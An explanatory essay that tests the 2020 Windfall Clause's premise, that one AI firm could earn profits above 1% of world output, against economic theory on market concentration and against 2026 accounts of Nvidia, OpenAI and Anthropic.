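# Will Transformative AI Concentrate Windfall-Scale Profits in a Few Firms?

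## What the 2020 report claimed and how large a windfall is

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by doing most of the work people are now paid to do. Economists have long asked how new machines affect the division of income between workers and the owners of capital. Transformative AI also raises the narrower question of whether one company, or a few, could capture larger gains than any company ever has.

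*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel, Carrick Flynn, Jade Leung and Allan Dafoe, gave a numerical answer to that question. They wrote it for the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Under the proposed clause, an AI firm would make a binding pledge early on to donate part of its profits if they ever became enormous relative to the world economy. The money would go to humanity at large, including people who had lost their work to AI. A reader commenting on *FHI Report*, a forum summary of the proposal, traced the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

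Such a pledge is of little use unless advanced AI could one day give a single firm annual profits of 1% or more of everything the world produces. The authors thought this possible because AI industries may drift towards one or a few dominant suppliers, and because AI may replace much human labor. They spent more pages on whether the pledge would be lawful than on whether such profits would occur.

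### Where the line lies

O'Keefe and colleagues define profits as income before income taxes, and windfall profits as "extremely high annual profits". Their indicative threshold for a windfall is 1% of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. In a conference paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) instead defined a windfall by its cause, as profits that a firm could not earn without economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. GovAI's short summary, *The Windfall Clause*, also ties the pledge to profits from "transformative AI".

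These definitions can cover different cases. A merger of the largest oil producers might create a firm with profits above 1% of GWP without any help from AI, and transformative AI might enrich almost everyone while leaving every firm well below that threshold. An advantage of the numerical definition is that one can check it against a firm's accounts.

The windfall threshold rises in dollar terms as the world economy grows. The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) latest forecast, dated October 2026 and charted in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), puts GWP for 2026 above $128 trillion. One percent of that is about $1.28 trillion, or roughly 4% of US output. For company accounts from 2025, the threshold is about $1.18 trillion, based on GWP of $118.2 trillion in the April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) or $118.4 trillion in the World Bank series in FRED's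 *Gross Domestic Product for World*.

All of these figures convert national output at market exchange rates, as O'Keefe and colleagues did. Adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries would raise the threshold for a windfall to $2.2 trillion, because IMF staff put 2026 world output at $222.8 trillion on that basis.

The 2020 report sketched a payment schedule with four brackets. As in a progressive income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket.

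| Annual profit as a share of GWP | The same in 2026 dollars | Share of that slice the firm donates |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | up to $128 billion | 0% |
| 0.1–1% | $128 billion to $1.28 trillion | 1% |
| 1–10% | $1.28 trillion to $12.8 trillion | 20% |
| 10–100% | above $12.8 trillion | 50% |

The 1% rate is roughly what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity, and the 20% rate is just under the American corporate tax rate of 21%. A firm with profits of 2% of GWP would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of GWP, 1% on those between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% on the rest. The total would be 0.209% of GWP, which is about a tenth of the firm's profits and about $268 billion a year at today's GWP.

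In a longer-range example, O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a firm that earns $5 trillion from AI in 2060, in 2010 dollars. They chose that year because AI researchers in a survey gave a median forecast of 2061 for AI outperforming people at all economically relevant tasks. The OECD projected a gross world product of $268 trillion for 2060, so the firm's profit would be just under 1.9% of the total. The firm would owe nothing on its first $268 billion, $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion, and $464 billion on the remaining $2.3 trillion, for a total of $488 billion.

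The 2020 report acknowledges in a footnote a weakness in its example, which is that the OECD projection may leave out advanced AI. If AI doubled the size of the 2060 economy, the same $5 trillion would be 0.93% of GWP and would no longer count as a windfall. To earn a windfall, a firm would therefore have to grow faster than the economy it is transforming.

### How close any firm had come

The authors compared the 2018 profits of the world's two most profitable companies with that year's gross world product (GWP) of $85.8 trillion. Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, made about $111 billion, or 0.129% of GWP. Apple made about $59.5 billion, which they give as approximately 0.06%, though their figures work out closer to 0.07%. They found no firm in history with profits above 1% of GWP, which in 2018 was $858 billion, nearly eight times Aramco's profit.

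The 2020 report contradicts itself on a small point. It places Aramco in the second bracket, but a page later it says that no existing firm earns enough to owe anything. Under the report's schedule, Aramco would have owed 1% of the roughly $25 billion it earned above the first threshold, or about $250 million.

A more serious problem is that these figures may measure the wrong kind of profit. The definition uses income before tax, but the report took the Aramco and Apple figures from a CNBC news story without saying whether they were before or after tax. Both appear to be net income, which is profit after tax. If so, the benchmarks are too low by that definition, and perhaps much too low for Aramco, a heavily taxed oil producer. If tax had taken half of Aramco's profit, the pre-tax figure would have been around $222 billion, or 0.26% of GWP.

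The conclusion still holds after the correction. Aramco kept $111 billion after tax, so its pre-tax profit would have been a windfall only if it had paid 87% of that profit in tax. Apple would have had to pay 93%, and it would have needed a tax rate above about 30% even to leave the lowest bracket. But the choice of measure will matter for any firm whose profit is near a threshold, and a comparison that mixes pre-tax and after-tax profits can be off by a factor of two.

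The authors also thought it unlikely that a firm's profits would jump quickly from the first bracket to the third. If they are right, a firm approaching a windfall would spend some time in the second bracket, earning between $128 billion and $1.28 trillion a year at today's GWP, and anyone reading its accounts could anticipate the windfall.

### How much the authors claimed

The 2020 report called a windfall "unlikely, but not implausible" and proposed the Windfall Clause for what it described as low-probability scenarios. It used a $5 trillion profit for ease of illustration and explicitly took no position on whether that figure was plausible.

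The report assumes one probability to calculate the pledge's expected cost to a firm. It supposes, "optimistically", that a firm in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, and that it would then owe $488 billion every year forever. Discounted at 10% a year, those payments have a present value of about $65 billion, so a 1% chance of owing them has an expected cost of about $650 million. That is some 60% more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away in cash that year. Nothing in the report supports the 1% as a forecast. The figure also applies to only one firm. If ten firms each had a 1% chance and only one could win, the chance that any of them earned a windfall would be 10%.

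The argument depends partly on the low odds of a windfall. American company directors must act in the company's interest, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue that they may lawfully sign away a fortune because the expected cost is small on the day they sign. Another commenter on the *FHI Report* summary, after checking with accountants, thought the obligation so remote that a company would not have to disclose it in its annual report. The proposal therefore works only if a windfall is likely enough to be worth planning for but unlikely enough that promising it away has a small expected cost. A reader who came to think a windfall likely would have more reason to want the clause, but also more reason to doubt that any firm would sign it.

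The authors considered the objection that no firm will ever earn enough to trigger the clause. They replied that the clause is meant to stay inactive in most futures, and that such profits, though hard to imagine now, are possible given how transformative AI could be. They described the brackets as a first attempt, which later versions could adjust so that the obligations were neither too likely nor too unlikely. They also said that other policies should deal with harms AI might do without producing a windfall.

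This is a reasonable defense of the clause, but it does little to support the premise. Lowering the brackets would make payments more likely without making a profit of 1% of GWP any more likely. The remark about AI's transformative nature concerns how much wealth AI might create, but the doubt is about how much of it one firm could keep. Steam power and electricity also transformed economies, and the authors found no firm from any era above the threshold.

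### What would have to be true

The premise is easier to test in pieces. A firm's profit as a share of GWP is the product of three numbers:

profit ÷ GWP = (sales in its market ÷ GWP) × (the firm's share of those sales) × (its pre-tax profit margin)

This is true by definition, so only the values are open to dispute. If a market has sales equal to 10% of GWP, and one firm has 40% of those sales and a 25% margin, the firm's profit is exactly 1% of GWP. In 2026 dollars, the market is worth $12.8 trillion a year, and the firm has $5.1 trillion in sales and $1.28 trillion in profit before tax. The table changes one number at a time, and its last row describes a complete monopoly with a very high margin.

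| Market sales (% of GWP) | Firm's share of sales | Pre-tax margin | Profit (% of GWP) | Profit at 2026 GWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 25% | 1% | $1.28 trillion |
| 5% | 40% | 25% | 0.5% | $640 billion |
| 20% | 40% | 25% | 2% | $2.56 trillion |
| 10% | 20% | 25% | 0.5% | $640 billion |
| 10% | 80% | 25% | 2% | $2.56 trillion |
| 10% | 40% | 10% | 0.4% | $512 billion |
| 10% | 40% | 50% | 2% | $2.56 trillion |
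| 2% | 100% | 50% | 1% | $1.28 trillion |

Halving any one factor halves the profit, so a firm can miss the windfall threshold by falling short on just one. Dominance alone is not enough, since even the monopolist in the last row needs a market with $2.56 trillion in annual sales. At a 10% margin, it would need a market five times as large. The factors can also fall together. A strong new rival takes some of the firm's sales and forces it to cut prices, which lowers both its market share and its margin. If prices fall faster than use grows, the market's total sales shrink too.

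Total sales across the world are larger than GWP, because GWP counts each good once, at its final value, while sales count flour when the miller sells it and again in the price of the bread. O'Keefe and colleagues overlook this when they doubt that any firm's profits will ever pass 10% of GWP. They reason that, at a 20% margin, such a firm would take in at least half of the world's revenue. It would need sales equal to half of GWP, which is less than half of world revenue but still implausibly large. The same correction makes the 10% market in the worked case somewhat less extreme than it sounds.

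The market in the formula need not be the market for AI, because the report counts as a "firm" anyone who "builds or utilizes" AI systems capable of generating a windfall. This could be a model developer, which trains general-purpose AI models and sells access to them, or a company that uses AI to take over drug development or freight and earns its profits there. It is less clear whether the definition includes a supplier like the chip designer Nvidia, which sells hardware to AI companies. A firm active in several industries adds up the formula's result for each, so four industries that each yield 0.25% of GWP make a windfall, even if the firm has a monopoly in none of them. Evidence that the market for AI models is small or competitive therefore counts against a windfall from selling models, but a firm could still earn one by using AI if it has some advantage in using it that its rivals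 cannot buy.

The formula leaves out how long the profits last. A firm that earned 1% of GWP for one year and then fell back would hardly change who owns the world's wealth, whereas ten such years would bring in about a tenth of a year's world output. The report's cost estimate depends heavily on the windfall lasting. If the $488 billion fell due once instead of every year, the expected cost of the pledge would drop from about $650 million to $65 million. Yet an endnote cites research which found that the typical half-life of a publicly traded company is about a decade, whatever its industry. That is an imperfect guide to how long profits last, since a company also stops trading when another buys it and carries on the business. Still, anyone who forecasts a lasting windfall has to explain why the firm would keep its position for longer than most firms survive.

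## Economic theory on whether an AI firm could win and keep the profits

There are four common arguments that one AI company could come to dominate. Training a model costs far more than running it, users' data may improve the product, one general model can serve many industries, and AI can speed up its owner's research. Any of these could give a firm a large market share, but that doesn't guarantee high profit margins, because a dominant firm may still have to sell at close to cost.

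### Expensive training and cheap use

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could, usually because fixed costs are high. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) apply this idea to general-purpose AI models. A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model. The marginal cost of answering another request is low, so average cost falls as use grows. Vipra and Korinek expect the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, with intense competition among less capable models.

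Suppose training costs $10 billion, each unit of use costs $1 to supply, and buyers want 10 billion units over a year. One firm can serve them all for $20 billion, or $2 a unit. If two equal firms split the market, each spends $10 billion on training and $5 billion on supply, so the same output costs $30 billion in total, or $3 a unit.

The single firm may still make no profit. It breaks even at $2 a unit. If it charges $3, it makes $10 billion, but a newcomer could sign up its customers at $2.50, train a rival model and make $5 billion. That threat can keep the price at $2 even if no rival ever appears.

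The threat is weaker if the newcomer must pay for training before it has any customers. A firm cannot recover its training costs by leaving the market. Once two firms have paid, each gains from any sale above $1, so each has a reason to undercut the other until the price nears $1. At that price, both cover their running costs but lose the $10 billion they spent on training. A newcomer that foresees this price war will stay out, so the unrecoverable cost of training can protect the incumbent and let it charge $3.

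In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024, published in *Economic Policy* in 2025), Korinek and Vipra thought the leading developers were close to a price war, with prices that barely covered running costs. They compared this to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut each other down to marginal cost, but warned that it may not last. Many digital platforms lost money for years before a shake-out left one or a few survivors, which could then raise prices. One firm can earn a windfall even when losses across the industry are heavy. If ten firms each spend $10 billion chasing a monopoly worth $100 billion, the industry breaks even, but the winner clears $90 billion.

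Prices can also stay above marginal cost if products differ or capacity is short. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) includes both in a formal model of the industry. In the model, a developer's price is the sum of its running cost, a premium that rises as its data centers fill up, and a markup that rises with its market share.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib reject the natural-monopoly argument in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), on the grounds that training is cheap relative to demand. In their example, $1 billion of training and about $5 billion of running costs bring in over $10 billion of revenue. This does not strictly refute the argument, because if running costs per unit are constant, any fixed cost makes one supplier cheaper than two. But the higher demand is relative to training costs, the less a second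 firm adds to the average cost. If buyers in the worked case wanted 100 billion units, the average cost would be $1.10 with one firm and $1.20 with two.

A windfall requires a far larger market. A firm that sold 10 trillion units a year at 13 cents above full cost would make a profit of $1.3 trillion, just over the threshold. At that volume, $10 billion of training adds a tenth of a cent per unit, which would hardly deter a well-funded rival. High training costs can protect a windfall only if they grow with the market. Korinek and Vipra note that simple extrapolation leads to trillion-dollar training costs by the end of the decade, which would reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. They leave open whether training costs or the market will grow faster.

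Imitation is a stronger reason to doubt that a leading AI firm could keep its profits. Goldstein and Salib argue that matching the best model six months later costs a fraction of what the leader spent. Training methods improve, and because capability rises slowly with computing power, a slightly weaker model needs much less of it. They cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months, which would cut a $10 billion bill to $2.5 billion after 16 months. Some developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A company can sell access to such a model without paying to train it, so it can make a profit while charging just over its running costs.

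The leader must therefore earn its money before imitators arrive. In the worked case, a firm that charges $3 needs six months of sales to recover its training costs, so it profits only if its lead lasts longer than that. Vipra and Korinek were more skeptical about imitation in 2023, citing research that found small models trained on a leader's outputs copied its answers to general questions but lacked its breadth. Goldstein and Salib could point to a later case, DeepSeek's V3, which far outperformed GPT-4 after a training run that cost about a twentieth as much, although that figure excludes the cost of earlier research.

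*Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (2024), a RAND report by Jon Schmid, Tobias Sytsma and Anton Shenk, sets out general criteria for a natural monopoly, adapts them to how developers produce models, and applies them to the market at the time. This is a sensible test for regulators, but a market large enough to produce a windfall could have a very different ratio of training costs to sales.

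### Data from users

A developer can improve its product by learning from what its users ask and which answers they accept. A better product attracts more users, who supply more data. This loop can create a monopoly only if the extra data keeps improving the product by amounts that customers notice and rivals have no other way to make the same improvements.

Korinek and Vipra think the loop matters but is not the main source of better models. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favor the firm that is behind if returns diminish fast enough. If each doubling of users improves a product by the same amount, a leader with 80 million users is one doubling ahead of a rival with 40 million, and another 10 million users would help the rival more than the leader.

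Zhang and Zhang try to find the point at which the loop takes over. They assume a fixed number of developers, four in the baseline case. Each gathers data in proportion to its sales, and the data gradually go stale. If developers turn usage into useful data quickly enough relative to the rate at which it goes stale, a small lead grows until one firm has the whole market. Otherwise leads fade and several firms coexist. The condition for a lead to grow is:

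(ηQ ÷ μD) × θ(1 − 1/N) × γ(1 − α) > δ₂

Here η is the rate at which usage Q yields data, and μ is the rate at which the stock of data D goes stale. θ is customers' sensitivity to capability, N is the number of firms, and γ(1 − α) is data's contribution to capability. δ₂ is the force that supposedly limits leads.

Zhang and Zhang did not measure whether the real industry is above or below the threshold. They describe their chosen baseline values as below it, but their formula puts those values above it. In a steady state, new data replace stale data, so ηQ equals μD and the first term is 1, whatever the two rates are. The rest of the left side is 1.875 × 0.845, or about 1.58, well above the 0.6 on the right. The role of δ₂, which measures how much faster a lagging firm's model loses value, is also a problem, because that faster loss should widen a lead rather than narrow it. The model illustrates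 how a market might tip, but it is poor evidence about whether the AI market will.

A more basic disagreement is about where useful data will come from. Zhang and Zhang expect training on human feedback and synthetic data to strengthen the loop. Goldstein and Salib expect users to matter less, because developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems in a virtual environment that checks its answers. Engineers can build such environments without a large user base, so a rival with enough money could make up for having fewer customers. But as Vipra and Korinek observe, methods that replace scarce data with simulation need more computing power, so access to computing power becomes a bigger barrier.

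### Customers who can switch

A developer may keep its customers because switching is a nuisance, even if a rival's model is as good. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a two-period formal model. An established developer sets a fee and decides how much technical information to publish. A business adapts the developer's AI model for its own users and gets better at doing so. In the second period, another developer offers a competing AI model. The quality of the underlying AI models stays fixed, so the result depends on fees and the cost of adaptation.

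Openness helps the business adapt the established model, but it also makes the rival's model easier to adopt. The developer's best strategy depends on how much the business learns from experience with its model:

- If the business learns little, the developer charges a high fee, publishes everything and lets the customer leave.
- If it learns more, the developer keeps the fee high but publishes less, so that switching is harder.
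- If it learns a great deal, the developer charges a low fee at first. The business then uses the model heavily and builds up experience that makes it want to stay, even though the developer publishes somewhat more.

Keeping a customer can therefore mean giving up profit early on, and it is harder if the customer's experience carries over to other models. Xu and colleagues find that a rule requiring full openness can backfire, because a developer that would have charged a low fee may give up on keeping the customer and raise its fee, which can lead the customer to adapt the model less than before. These results concern one business choosing between two suppliers, so they provide little evidence on whether one supplier would dominate a whole economy.

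### One model for many industries

The same AI model can check computer code, plan a holiday and answer customers' questions with small adjustments for each, so it may be cheaper for one developer to serve many industries than for each industry to develop its own. Vipra and Korinek conclude that, at the extreme, developers may "compete for the entire economy". O'Keefe and colleagues also expected general systems to favor large firms, which could combine data from neighboring fields. They added that if skills transfer poorly between fields, AI might instead produce many monopolies, each confined to one industry.

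AI's generality makes a windfall easier in one way, by providing the enormous market it needs. Falling prices need not shrink that market. Zhang and Zhang show that total spending on AI rises if businesses respond strongly enough to lower prices by building systems that use much more of it. For example, if the price halves and use triples, spending goes up by half.

But generality also exposes a firm to competition in all its markets at once. If a company sells one general model to both medicine and freight, it could lose its pricing power in both when another developer releases an equally good model. A company with separate monopolies in the two industries would probably lose them at different times, to different rivals.

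The developer also has to collect its share of the gains in each industry. Vipra and Korinek give the example of a shoe manufacturer, which gets the most from a model by adapting it with the company's own historical data. The developer lacks this data, which should help the manufacturer bargain if several developers want its business. A developer could avoid bargaining by making shoes itself, but it would then need factories, suppliers and customers.

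Software companies that build on general models are more exposed. Zhang and Zhang describe a "Wrapper Trap", in which general models take over tasks faster than these companies can add new ones. But in their baseline, this erodes only 2% of such a company's specialized know-how and software each year.

### AI that speeds up its owner's research

A developer with better AI than its rivals can use it to build the next model sooner. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop and think it could eventually create a large monopoly. That would happen only if further progress does not become difficult too quickly and rivals cannot get similar help from AI.

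Suppose a lab takes 12 months to build its first new generation of models, then 6 months, then 3, then 1.5, as each generation speeds up work on the next. A rival follows the same schedule but starts six months later. At month 12, the leader has finished one generation and the rival none. By month 22.5, the leader has finished four and the rival only one. The rival is still six months behind, but the lead has grown from one generation to three.

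If progress then stalls, the rival catches up six months later. The leader's long-run profits would depend on what it did during its short period of great superiority. It might sign long contracts, buy up scarce computing power or develop products that rivals could not easily copy. But if progress keeps accelerating, a six-month delay could leave rivals further and further behind.

If the leading firm sells its best model, rivals can use it in their own research. Keeping the model secret prevents this, but then the firm earns nothing from it unless it uses the model to make money in other industries. The leader also has to keep spending to improve its model. In Zhang and Zhang's baseline, if the technological frontier advances by 10% a year, a developer that stops improving its model loses nearly 30% of the model's economic value each year.

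### How much of the value innovators keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that US innovators kept about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations. The rest went mainly to consumers, through lower prices. Nordhaus attributed the low figure to innovators initially capturing only about 7% of the value, and to competition then eroding their extra profits by roughly 20% a year.

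Even at 2.2%, a windfall is possible if AI creates enough value. Suppose AI's contribution appears fully in GWP and a single firm receives the 2.2% each year. AI would then have to raise world output by about 83% for the firm to reach the windfall threshold, which rises with GWP. If two firms split the 2.2% equally, AI would have to make the world economy 11 times as large. With three equal firms, no amount of growth would be enough, because each would keep only 0.73% of the added output.

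This calculation is somewhat too strict. Nordhaus counted only profits above an ordinary return on capital, while the windfall threshold applies to all profits. The 2.2% is also an average over many innovations, and a windfall would by definition be an extreme case.

Advanced AI might differ from most innovations because its owner can use it to compete in other industries instead of selling it. Suppose that AI cuts the cost of a service from $100 to $20. If only one firm has the AI, it can charge $99, take the whole market and keep $79 of the $80 saving, leaving $1 for its customers. If it can do this in any industry, Nordhaus's average for past innovations is a poor guide to its profits.

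But once a second firm has equally good AI, the price can fall towards $20, and nearly all of the gain goes to customers. The result depends much more on how many firms have such AI than on how powerful it is. A firm entering many industries would also need licenses, equipment and customers' trust, and the owners of those assets could demand a share. The 2.2% figure is reasonable evidence that competition usually erodes profits, but it cannot rule out a windfall for a firm that keeps its AI to itself for years.

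### Suppliers and governments

If model developers compete fiercely, some of the profit may go to their suppliers. Suppose in the worked case a chip company has no serious rival and raises its prices, so that each unit costs developers $1.50 instead of $1. On 10 billion units the chip company collects an extra $5 billion, while price competition may leave the developers with no profit. Korinek and Vipra find this pattern in 2024, when many developers competed with each other but nearly all depended on Nvidia's chips. Skilled researchers are also scarce, and their high pay further reduces developers' profits.

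A company can respond by owning more of the supply chain. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, which Goldstein and Salib count as a challenge to Nvidia's near-monopoly. A company that owns a scarce input and also develops a leading model could keep profits that it would otherwise split with another company. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warns that established technology companies can also use their control of computing, data and distribution to stifle competition.

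Governments can limit profits through competition law, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that US antitrust law does not forbid a monopoly won without anticompetitive conduct. A developer that became dominant by building the best model could lawfully stay dominant. Selling below cost to drive out rivals may be illegal in several jurisdictions, but Vipra and Korinek note that it is hard to prove.

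Vipra and Korinek suggest that governments may need to regulate the most advanced developers like public utilities. In the worked example, a price cap of $2 would let a monopolist cover its costs and earn nothing more. Goldstein and Salib oppose such controls for now, because the prospect of some monopoly profit encourages companies to innovate.

An income tax would reduce what shareholders keep, but not the pre-tax profit that counts towards a windfall. Expropriation would go further, and O'Keefe and colleagues list it among the political risks that might persuade a firm to sign the Windfall Clause. But a government may be reluctant to weaken a company it sees as a national asset. Vipra and Korinek observed in 2023 that US technology companies were already citing competition with China in their lobbying.

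## Company accounts and market shares through 2026

In 2026, a chip company has the largest profit directly traceable to AI. Money enters the industry when people and businesses pay for applications such as chatbots and coding tools. Application companies pay model developers, developers pay cloud companies for computing, and cloud companies buy chips. Some firms work in several layers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell both applications and access to their models, and Google is active in all four layers.

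### Nvidia and the 2020 thresholds

Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending October 25, 2026, about double that of a year earlier. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 74.8%. After $9.2 billion of research and other operating expenses, its operating income was $77.5 billion. Its net income, after tax, was $65.3 billion.

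The windfall threshold applies to profit before tax. Nvidia expects a tax rate of 16–18% this year, which implies a pre-tax profit of $78–80 billion for the quarter, so operating income is a close stand-in. Operating income is also steadier because it excludes gains from outside the main business. In the quarter to April, those gains were large enough to raise Nvidia's net income ($58.3 billion) above its operating income ($53.5 billion).

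At the rate of its latest quarter, Nvidia would earn $310 billion a year, or 0.24% of this year's GWP. That would put it in the second bracket of the 2020 schedule, where it would owe 1% of its profit above $128 billion, or about $1.8 billion. Its profit would have to grow about fourfold to count as a windfall. Its operating income over the past four quarters was about $239 billion, or 0.19% of GWP. On the after-tax basis that the 2020 report seems to have used for Saudi Aramco's 0.129%, Nvidia's latest quarter, annualized, comes to 0.20% of GWP.

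Nvidia's operating income rose 115% in a year, and two more years of such growth would take it to about $1.4 trillion, roughly where the threshold would then be. But the company's forecast suggests a slowdown. According to an automated summary of its filing, secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion next quarter, a gross margin of 71–72% and operating expenses of about $11 billion, which implies operating income of about $82 billion. Because the quarter has an extra week, profit per week would be slightly lower than now. In the quarter to July, Nvidia's revenue was $96.2 billion, against a forecast of $91 billion. Even if it beat its forecast by as much again, its weekly profit would grow by only about 5% in the quarter, while doubling in a year requires growth of 19% a quarter.

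An accounting inquiry adds some doubt. Dina (2026), in *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008*, reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission is examining potential accounting issues at Nvidia and whether its disclosures misled investors. The inquiry is at an early stage and may end without charges, and the press has not established which issues it covers. Reports point to Nvidia's decision to break down sales by the country of customers' headquarters instead of their billing addresses. Singapore then disappeared from the list, after sales booked there had risen 70% to $104 billion. That change alone would not alter total profit. Nvidia would fall back into the lowest bracket only if it lost nearly 60% of its reported operating income.

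### Who pays for the chips

Part of Nvidia's profit may come from spending that cannot last. About $60 billion of its quarterly revenue, just over half, came from hyperscalers, the giant cloud and internet companies. Another $47.5 billion, nearly triple the amount a year earlier, came from specialist AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses.

The giant technology companies have large profits. TechSpot's *The AI boom is happening at seven companies* (2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, found rising profit margins at seven big technology companies, including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and flat margins across the rest of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The cloud companies among them can therefore pay for many chips out of earnings, but some of those earnings come from advertising, software and retail rather than AI.

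Model developers rely more on investors. OpenAI made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. Even if it had spent that much of investors' money on Nvidia's chips, the spending would have made up only about 9% of Nvidia's revenue. So developers' current losses are too small to explain most of the chip profit. A bigger risk is that cloud companies are buying chips for demand that may not arrive.

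Chip sales depend on how fast computing capacity grows, so they can fall sharply even while people use AI as much as ever. Suppose cloud companies own 100 chips and replace 20 a year. If they also add 50 one year, they buy 70 in total. If they then stop expanding, they buy only 20 the next year, and chip sales fall by more than two-thirds.

Long contracts make a sudden stop less likely. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to computing and infrastructure. Half of that is due by the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027, slightly more than its current annualized sales. Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) points out that Anthropic's customers have made no matching commitment and can leave at any time. Nvidia also has supply commitments,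 which rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter.

The research firm Gartner estimates that companies may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure by the end of 2030, according to TechSpot. Customers that had overbought would probably order less from Nvidia, though the write-downs would not reduce the profit it has already earned.

In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur calculate how much revenue it would take to recover a projected $4–8 trillion of AI infrastructure investment by the early 2030s. Over five years at a 5% net margin, it would take $16–32 trillion a year. The upper figure is a quarter of GWP. The estimate is probably too pessimistic, because net profit is calculated after deducting depreciation. A firm that depreciates its data centers over five years has already recovered their cost if it breaks even over that period.

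### What the model developers earn

OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November. The Wall Street Journal reported that the annualized figure had barely changed in two months, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

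Anthropic published its results in a securities filing before it listed on the stock market. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $11.6 billion the previous quarter and $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The loss includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for an employee donation program. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, Anthropic's operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, largely because it bought expensive computing at short notice.

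Some of Anthropic's apparent revenue lead over OpenAI comes from a difference in accounting. Anthropic counts sales made through partners in full, while OpenAI's $50 billion figure does not include them in full. Axios reported in October 2026 that a widely quoted $70 billion figure for OpenAI had been adjusted upward to match Anthropic's method.

Anthropic also recorded a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, on revenue of $33.2 billion. Sacra, a company-research firm, attributes $94.3 billion of the loss to non-cash changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Investors can exchange such notes for shares, so Anthropic's obligation grew as the company became more valuable. The 2020 report defines profit as income before tax, which would include these charges. A firm could therefore show a large loss under the Windfall Clause because investors expected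 it to be very profitable later.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is close to a windfall. Their annualized revenues of $50 billion and $68 billion total less than 0.1% of gross world product, so both would stay in the lowest bracket even if they had no costs. At a 15% margin, Anthropic would need annual sales of $8.5 trillion to earn a windfall, about 125 times its current rate. At a 50% margin, it would need $2.56 trillion, about 38 times its current rate.

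Fast growth could close such a gap quickly. If Anthropic kept growing by 47% a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, it would reach $2.56 trillion in annual sales in under two and a half years. But its growth had already slowed from 144% in the second quarter, and the company warns investors in its filing not to expect comparable rates.

There is even less evidence so far that AI has raised profits at the businesses that use it. Slok found no rise in revenue per worker outside the seven technology companies, and said other firms treat AI use as a cost to limit. AI may still be useful to these firms despite their flat margins, since competition may have forced them to pass the savings on to customers. But no company yet appears to have used AI to take over other industries and keep the gains.

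### Concentration from chips to models

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration along the supply chain with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of squared percentage market shares. The index is 10,000 for a monopoly, and US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Most of the figures describe 2025 markets, based on what was known in July 2026.

| Layer | Leading share | Concentration index |
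|---|---|---|
| AI models, by usage | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 |
| AI chips | 86% (one firm) | at least 7,396 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines for printing the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

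Akimitsu gives no index for AI chips, but an 86% share alone would contribute 7,396 to one. The pattern fits the company accounts. The chip market is highly concentrated and very profitable, while many developers compete to sell models.

A market can have a high index and still be too small to produce a large profit. China produces 99% of the world's gallium, a metal used in chips, so the gallium market's index, measured by country, is 9,804. But the world produced only about 909,000 kilograms in 2025. Even at $1,000 a kilogram, total sales would be less than $1 billion.

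The model market is especially hard to measure. Its index is only about 490, equivalent to some 20 firms of equal size, when market shares are based on the number of leading models each firm released in 2025. That method gives a model hardly anyone uses the same weight as one with millions of customers. The usage figure of 1,150 comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to many models. Its customers probably switch models more readily than most, and its data exclude ChatGPT subscriptions and companies' direct purchases from developers.

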